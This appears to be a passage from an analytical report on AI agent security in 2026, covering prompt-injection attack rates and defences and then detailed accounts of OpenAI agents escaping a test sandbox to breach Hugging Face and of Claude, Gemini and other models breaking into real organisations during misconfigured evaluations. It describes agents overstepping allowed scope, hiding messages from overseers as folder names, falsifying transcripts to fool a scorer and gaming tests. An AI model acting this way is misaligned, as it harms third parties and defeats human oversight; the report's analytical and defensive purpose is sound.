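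By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting far lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives as 0.2 percent on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. Within 15 attempts, Meta's Muse Spark failed 16.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 percent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. This is progress, but a model with a true failure rate of 2 percent would still pass 129 independent tests about 7 percent of the time. Attackers can also reach many agents at once. If a million agents read the same malicious page and 0.2 percent followed its instructions, the attacker would control 2,000 of them.

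More training doesn't reliably remove the remaining failures. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may contain many repeats of the same attack.

Attacks outside the laboratory still look crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found 32 percent more malicious injections on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. Some injections were pranks, but one contained a complete PayPal transaction for any agent able to make payments. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found a sophisticated campaign.

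Defenders can exploit the same weakness. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes a test by the security company Tracebit on a simulated company network, where decoy passwords contained text that triggers a model's safety refusals. Attacking agents completed at least one route through the network in 91 percent of runs without the text and 15 percent with it. Tracebit had not tested models without safety training, which a serious attacker might prefer.

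### Limiting what the agent may do

Some designers assume that a model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and they restrict what can happen when it does. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a related rule based on the "lethal trifecta", three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them blocks the theft but also makes the agent less useful. An email assistant that can't read strangers' messages, or can't reply, leaves much of the work to its owner.

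Another approach divides the agent in two. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces the idea to operating systems. One model chooses the actions, and a second, quarantined model handles untrusted data. CaMeL, a design from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, adds ordinary software that enforces rules. Suppose someone asks such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice if it is under £200:

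1. The first model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's email, extracts the amount and account number, and pays if the amount is under £200.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values.
3. The software that runs the program records that both values came from an email.
4. Before paying, that software checks a policy, for instance that money may go to an account number from an email only if the owner has approved the account.

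Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The email can still supply a false account number, and only the policy would stop a payment to that account.

Planning everything beforehand also works poorly for some tasks, because what an agent should do next may depend on what it has just read. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore untrusted material and pass short hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. The limit on hint length controls the trade-off between usefulness and security, and the design offers no formal guarantee.

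Policies are hard to write in advance because an agent's task changes with every request. If another model writes them, the protection again depends on a model's judgement. The agent could ask the user to approve each step, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may click through without reading.

### Whether the vulnerability belongs to the system

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and should enforce security outside it. In all 11 of the real attacks on agents that the paper examines, information reached somewhere it should not have. At least six of the attacks involved an agent with more permissions than it needed.

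One of the attacks was on Claude Code. Its developers required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but they had exempted one by mistake. Text hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to send out secret keys. Requiring approval for the command would have closed this route without any change to the model.

That is good evidence that fixing the system can work, but it doesn't rule out the model as a cause. Most of the 11 attacks aimed at taking data, so a count of improper information flows was bound to be high. If GPT-5.6 Sol fails ten times as often as Opus 5 on the same benchmark, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 would also prevent many incidents, even in a badly designed system.

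When a prompt injection leads an agent to cause harm, the attacker is the one who acted, but several other causes contributed. The model's tendency to follow injected text counts as a propensity, because nobody entitled to ask for the action did so. The agent's permissions belong to containment, and they usually determine how bad the harm is. The same injection might spoil a summary in one system and empty a bank account in another. A company that knows of the weakness and still gives an agent all three parts of the trifecta has made an operational decision that contributes to the harm.

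An ordinary user may never have decided what an agent can access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has no developer setting its access policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. Hardy's story is a reason to check when the permissions changed. A model that only summarised web pages may have been safe enough until someone connected it to a payment service, and in that case the connection explains the incident better than the model does.

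Investigators also need a record of what the agent read. Without one, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can look like one that acted on its own, as OpenAI's agent did in July. The agent's account may not help, since successful attacks in the contest usually left no sign in the agent's reply. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool.

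### The test of defences

Judged by whether existing defences still work, prompt injection is a stronger candidate for a new kind of risk than AI systems' skill at intrusion. When skilled attacks are cheap, defenders can no longer rely on attackers not to bother, but patches, barriers and monitoring still work. A standard engineering fix, separating commands from data, fails against prompt injection because current language models have no place to apply it. Strengthening that fix would not help, and a model that resists 99.8 percent of attempts could still fail on the next one.

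The failure occurs only inside the model. Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which a separate program authorises actions, and restrictions such as CaMeL's remain sound if their designers write good policies and implement them correctly. The confused deputy is also an old problem, and it has an even older precedent outside software. No company can ensure that a persuasive letter will never fool its employees, so companies limit what one employee can pay or sign alone. Agents need similar limits, whereas a database can use parameterised queries to avoid treating a customer's surname as a command.

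## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at OpenAI. They began the intrusion themselves, and no outsider hijacked or directed them. It is the best-documented intrusion that AI agents began by themselves. OpenAI has published a technical report on what the agents did and what its staff noticed, and Hugging Face has described the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI also let three outside researchers read the agents' records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

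### The test environment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a walled-off space for running programs, with no direct connection to the internet. The containers got their software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. Many containers logged in to this server with the same credential.

The arrangement had two weaknesses. The agents could reach the server, which could reach the internet, so any flaw that made the server fetch something other than a package gave them a way out. The agents also shared the server, so one could leave something there for another to find.

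The test, ExploitGym, ran with production safeguards off, as is usual for such tests. Each agent was instructed to use only its assigned vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

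### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need an exploit, because the shared credential already let them write to the server.

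By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not report what the team did about it. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents on an unrelated research task found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's site.

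On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and made themselves its administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was probing large numbers of ports. After responders had worked out that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

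The agents spent another week inside Artifactory before the volume of their activity brought it down late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the outage on 5 July found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with programs the agents could use to run commands on the server. The staff took the server offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one, removed the shared credential from new research runs and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

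### From a second message board to Hugging Face

The repairs worked only briefly. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Apart from one June run, the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC). Shortly after midnight on 8 July, an agent was reading a public bug tracker on the internet.

The repairs had also failed to stop the agents from communicating. An agent with permission to install packages could also create a folder on the server, and other agents could see the folder's name, so the agents wrote messages as folder names. The main message board started this way late on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

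Hugging Face interested them because it hosts datasets about AI tests, possibly including records of other models' attempts at tasks like theirs. Some agents began by requesting access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few got it. Others heard nothing back, or wanted data that nobody could request. The intrusion developed alongside these requests:

- On 9 July agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. It gave them a more convenient route to the internet than Artifactory did. Modal's own systems were not affected.
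- On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset built so that Hugging Face's server, while processing it, returned some of its own settings, including credentials. That afternoon another agent succeeded in running commands on Hugging Face's machines.
- By early on 12 July, less than 13 hours after the first command, agents had administrator-level access in several clusters. During the day they collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system.
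- On 13 July they downloaded source code through Hugging Face's private network and proposed a change to one of its private code repositories, which nobody accepted. Hugging Face shut them out the same day.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, gained root access on at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private user data, including a 731-megabyte file from another hacking benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the company checked that its own published software was clean.

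OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the timing agree. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs on a sandbox the agents had used, and that the last was at 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's server to 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours earlier. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside, a figure skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a company blog post, 44 percent of the recovered actions took place on 11 July.

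The attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs but do not know which. The stoppage was probably luck, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack yet.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents, by contrast, ran with their safeguards switched off. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

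### Where people could have stopped it

The first three columns below follow OpenAI's account. The last is a judgement about what would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | What would probably have prevented the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Not reported | Ending the agents' ability to write to a shared server |
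| 27 June | A port sweep, which they traced to ExploitGym agents | Advised that the run could continue | Pausing all such tests until the agents could no longer communicate |
| 5 July | Agents in control of Artifactory as administrators | Rebuilt it and blocked the known routes | Cutting the agents off from Artifactory |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed hacking tests | Keeping the tests off until someone had attacked the new set-up and failed |
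| 8 to 13 July | Nothing, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | An alert on the first escape, and someone to act on it |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity on Artifactory | Began stopping the tests within six hours | Nothing, since Hugging Face had already shut the agents out |

The decision of 7 July is the clearest missed opportunity, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the tests that started then. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the containers' access to Artifactory, and it later removed the server from that environment. Blocking access two weeks earlier would have cut the agents off from both their message board and their main route out. Some tests could not have run without packages. Agents this persistent might also have found another way, but they would have had to start again.

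Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended that break-in, but by itself it would not have prevented OpenAI from launching the July tests on the same server a week later. The alert was valuable mainly as a reason to investigate how agents in separate containers were communicating.

Acting in May might have changed the model as well as the environment. The research agents that revived the board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that this kind of conduct sometimes earned the model a reward during training. The gap in containment may therefore have strengthened the tendency that containment was later needed to restrain. An investigator who attributes the open server to "operations" and the agents' conduct to "the model" would miss that the open server probably contributed to the conduct.

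The warnings also failed to reach the right people, a problem that no sandbox or detector would have fixed. One team knew about the message board in May and the responders knew in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

From 8 to 13 July, the failure was in monitoring. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research runs. OpenAI claims that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the software after the incident, knowing what had happened.

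An earlier alert would have helped only if OpenAI's teams had responded to it better than they did to the alert in June. OpenAI now expects them to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have paused the June run, because the alert was genuine.

OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until 19 July, and then only because of a separate break-in on its own systems. Agents running on another internal model found a signing key and some code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. From there they moved into OpenAI's cloud systems. Between the alert at 12:03 and 17:37, when staff began stopping the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained root access on a server. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, but as a customer worried about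 its own data.

Hugging Face could have done more too. It has since fixed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing that let the agents run code. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. This change suggests that no one was alerted that quickly in July.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

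OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the board. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began took part. That percentage overstates how likely a typical agent was to attack, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task.

Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to learn the answers. But they thought a correct flag would not be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the benchmark's AI judge to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

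These agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to deceive a judge that OpenAI had not set up. Any of them could have submitted a calculated flag and passed.

OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. When they classified each agent by one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The two motives overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had handled them, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Wijk and colleagues' account is still better supported than OpenAI's,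 because it explains why agents that could already calculate their flags kept going.

The difference affects the remedy. Hiding solutions more carefully would not have deterred an agent that already had the answer. Telling the agents how OpenAI would actually score them might have removed the main reason for the attack, although many would then have cheated with calculated flags.

### What they knew, and what they concealed

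Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Anthropic's model, by contrast, mistook real systems for part of its test.

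A few agents did limit themselves. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third wanted to use the hacked computer at Modal to email the owner of a private dataset, but asked the board first. The agent that vetoed the email as social engineering had itself posted the stolen credentials and built the first malicious dataset. Such restraint is hard to rely on, because it prevented a misleading email but not the break-in.

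None of the agents tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another saw no user it could tell.

Agents also falsified the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 percent), for example by making it look as if one command had run when the computer had executed another. The true share is probably higher, because the investigators' search missed some known cases. Every case they found was a small test of the technique. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer and hardly ever said they were trying to fool people, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about their aim. But a false record can mislead an investigator whatever its purpose, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

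OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the logs and transcripts were different records, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, an agent's transcript is weaker evidence than a log kept on a machine the agent could not reach.

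### How well the agents worked together

The agents organised themselves far more than any earlier software in this comparison. The Morris worm's copies could coordinate only to decide which of them would quit. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and used agreed words to reserve a job or veto a plan. One agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

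Some agents also risked their own tests to help the others. The agents were trying to find out what happened when the scorer checked a flag, but each agent's run ended once it submitted an answer. Agents near the end of their budgets therefore left behind scripts that would report to the board when the scorer ran. One script reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent working alone could not have learned this, because its run would have ended before the report arrived.

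But much of the effort was wasted. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and they spent days trying and failing to predict when their containers would restart. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar skill probably could not have, but say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted.

The agents also used the board to give each other instructions that nobody at OpenAI had written. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 did so at least partly because of an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. These messages resemble prompt injection, except that they came from other agents taking the same test. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more wary of messages from unverified channels.

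### How far the evidence can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, but on OpenAI's terms. They agreed seven questions with the company, which set the period to be covered as 26 June to 13 July. Their remit therefore excluded the warnings in May and the break-in of 19 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair.

As a result, outsiders have examined the agents' conduct much more closely than the conduct of OpenAI's staff. The history of missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Much of the history embarrasses OpenAI, which is a reason to believe what it includes, but the company may still have left things out, such as what happened after the team saw the board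 in May.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to quoting 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They stand by their findings, but admit that some drafting decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

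They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, they had at most about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which turned out to cover only about 30 percent of the agents' activity in the attack. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether this larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set. They estimate that the set covers a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

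Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One, for instance, played down the dishonest labels an attacking agent had put on a malicious code change. The investigators checked what they could and noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident they would have caught any.

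The number of agents on the board comes from a simple text search and the number of messages from sorting by fixed patterns, so people can check both. The figures for attackers, motives and falsified records depend on a model's reading of long, obscure transcripts and are better treated as estimates. The two reports also disagree on a smaller point. OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in the batch of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues count two.

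The investigators could not question the main model or rerun it because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They could describe what the agents did under one set of conditions but could not test which condition mattered most.

### How OpenAI divides the cause

OpenAI groups its lessons under security and alignment, without saying how much weight each deserves. Under alignment, it describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": unsolvable tasks, a model that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. Under security, it lists unexpected coordination, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect routes to the internet. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

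By July, most of this was no longer unexpected. Agents had built a message board and escaped to the internet in May, and had taken over Artifactory in June. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had generally tended to make such boards since at least May. An attack of this scale on another company was new, but OpenAI's records contained precedents for nearly every step that made it possible.

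The unknown flaws are a weaker excuse than they first appear, for a similar reason. The software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight of them, and no patch was available for the one that agents used in July. But the agents had already found and used an unknown flaw in the same product in June, so OpenAI had good reason to expect another, even though it could not have known which one.

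OpenAI's remark that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" comes from a passage about defence, which also says that such groups make attackers much more capable and that basic precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems apart, are as vital as ever. The incident supports the last point. The first message board depended on a credential that gave agents more access than they needed, and the second depended on a server that they should not have shared. Both are old mistakes that a human intruder could also have exploited.

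The agents made those mistakes more damaging because hundreds of them searched for openings at the same time, shared what they found, and kept going for days. OpenAI's new design therefore assumes that agents will break through any single barrier, and it puts two independent layers of network isolation around risky runs. Layered defense is also an old principle, but the earlier design had relied heavily on one package server.

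Beyond its work on the network, the company ended all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it on 25 July, and it is now changing how it trains later models. It would have had little reason to change its training if it had thought an insecure server was the only cause.

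## Breaches in misconfigured tests, and the dispute over blame

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests to check whether its own models had ever reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The company found a fourth in August, and OpenAI, Meta and Google reported similar breaches. In most of these cases someone had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, so they are stronger evidence for blaming operational failure than the Hugging Face intrusion is.

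### Four breaches by Claude models

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built for Anthropic, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, which was false, and did not specify there which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

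In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It noted that this was a real website, then downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same business was attacked in four separate runs of the exercise.

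During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and many email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for one, then eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors checking new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the vendor's live database.

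An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other machines in search of the target and concluded that neighbouring ones belonged to other contestants. It broke into some of them and stopped when it recognised a real company.

The fourth case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped it, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's July search had missed the case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

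### Other developers, and the evaluator's account

OpenAI disclosed a breach in one of Irregular's tests on 4 August. *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, reports that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain, and that OpenAI said the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor used a zero-day. Meta disclosed a breach a day later. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given a model internet access. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and notes that its cyber risk was rated no higher than moderate.

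Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In May, Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag test. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* explains that the evaluators had given a fictional target a real company's domain name. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one system and used credentials from public code repositories to enter the other two. Google's Heather Adkins said that Gemini stopped in all three instances. Google had told the companies and US authorities, but said it had not told the public partly because Gemini had stopped.

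Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario about a malicious employee. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed nobody used, but their checks missed a little-known domain. They gave the models the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, but in a handful of runs the models targeted the real domain. Irregular adds that the site lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily have exploited it. It concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any model.

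The single scenario explains the four Opus 4.7 runs but not Anthropic's other three cases, which took place in different exercises and harmed organisations that no one had confused with a fictional target. Those cases share only the open internet connection, and the two companies have not fully explained why it was open. Anthropic says there was a misunderstanding and that neither side knew about the connection. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but also that some realistic tests need controlled internet access.

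Irregular puts the breaches at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's July figures agree, with six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates are a poor measure of how the models behave, because in most runs the models never faced the choice of whether to attack an outside system. Suppose that in 10,000 runs only ten agents get stuck and notice that they can reach a stranger's system, and one of them attacks it. The breach rate is 1 in 10,000, but the model's propensity to attack in that position is 1 in 10. Opus 4.7's propensity was probably much higher. When Anthropic restarted its run from points after it had found the real business, the model interacted with the business's site again about 69 percent of the time, though usually only to read from it.

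### The Medicare case and later disclosures

An OpenAI agent was conducting research when it entered an Australian government system, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. A badly built hacking test therefore cannot explain the breach. Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, reported in September that OpenAI agents had tried to extract data from several organisations, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to AI Central, prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that one agent had accessed public and non-public files in a database of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and written files to an internal server.

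Research agents usually have internet access on purpose, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had asked this one to break into anything. The accounts also don't establish how it reached the non-public files. If someone had left them exposed, the agent may have done little more than try unlisted addresses.

OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the activity on 10 September. According to AI Central, the company had detected it three months earlier, while other reports say OpenAI learned of it in August. The activity dates back to at least March.

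OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents meddled with dozens of US government sites, according to TechRadar's *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*, by an executive at the security company HackerOne. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays an Axios report, says that the two companies and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of problematic actions, most of which caused no known real-world harm. That total is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in an adversarial test with a task it could not otherwise complete, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million such runs.

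| Case | Internet open by mistake? | Did the agent defeat a working control? | Reason to think the target real? | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Not to leave the test; it exploited weak security at the business | Yes, and it said so | Anthropic, in July; the earliest of its first three cases date from April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | It got around PyPI's checks on new accounts | Yes, but it explained the signs away | PyPI removed the package within about an hour; Anthropic found the run in July |
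| Anthropic research model | Yes | Not to leave the test; it used exposed credentials and a common web attack | Mixed signs at first, then a company name it recognised | Anthropic, in July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Not to leave the test; it used a password from a file | Some; it rarely considered the possibility | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Yes | No escape or zero-day, according to OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
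| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | No escape, according to Irregular | Unclear | Unclear; Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google's Gemini | Yes | It guessed passwords at one company and used exposed ones at two | Probably, since it stopped each time | Unclear; Google confirmed it on 18 September |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare data | Probably open on purpose | Unclear | Yes, since no fictional target was involved | OpenAI, between June and August |

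The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI, which removed the package automatically, is the only victim or bystander here whose defences are known to have reacted at the time.

### Open doors and broken doors

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* distinguishes behaviour outside the scope of a test from escape from a sandbox. Its example is a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In July, Anthropic drew a similar distinction between OpenAI's agents, which had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test, and Claude, which had left by an open path. Mythos 5 did need credentials to reach the internet, but it found them inside the exercise, and finding credentials is part of what such exercises test.

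The comparison with an open door only describes how the agents got out of the test. The open connection let Claude reach the victims' systems, but it did not make Claude break into them. Those systems had their own boundaries, which the agents crossed by guessing passwords, using stolen credentials and attacking web applications. PyPI's registration checks occupied Mythos 5 for most of its session.

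An agent that breaks out of a secured test shows both skill and a willingness to cross a barrier. An agent that gets out through a misconfiguration shows little about its skill, and the people who misconfigured the test clearly contributed to whatever follows. Its later actions are the evidence of its propensity. Infosecurity Magazine calls the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "different classes of failure", which is right for containment and capability. But applying that distinction to propensity would make a Claude model that attacks a company it knows to be real look better than an OpenAI agent that does the same, only because Claude's test was less secure.

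Irregular had supplied the right addresses, but Opus 4.7 chose the wrong one itself after the right one had not produced the flag. An ordinary vulnerability scanner limited to the supplied addresses would have stayed inside the simulation and reported finding nothing. If it had been given the wrong address, it would have probed the real business too, and might have found the same weaknesses.

The research model's search is closer to what older software did. The Mirai worm tried factory-set passwords on whatever devices it could reach, and Horizon3 says that its 2019 prototype strayed through a misconfigured firewall. Mythos 5's conduct has no such precedent. When it could not register an account, it looked for a phone number and then for money to buy one, which a scanner would not have done.

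Agents also differ from scanners in that they can stop for a reason. The research model and Gemini both broke off their attacks, and the early Opus 4.6 issued a request to quit when its task became impossible. A scanner that loses its target usually records an error and finishes. A scanner would have been safer in that January case, partly because it doesn't need permission to fail.

### What Claude had reason to believe

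In July, Anthropic judged its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had been misled and had arguably been reasonable to believe it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

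The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summarises the September findings by saying that the environment misled the model and "the model believed it". This account fits Anthropic's July explanation better than its revised one.

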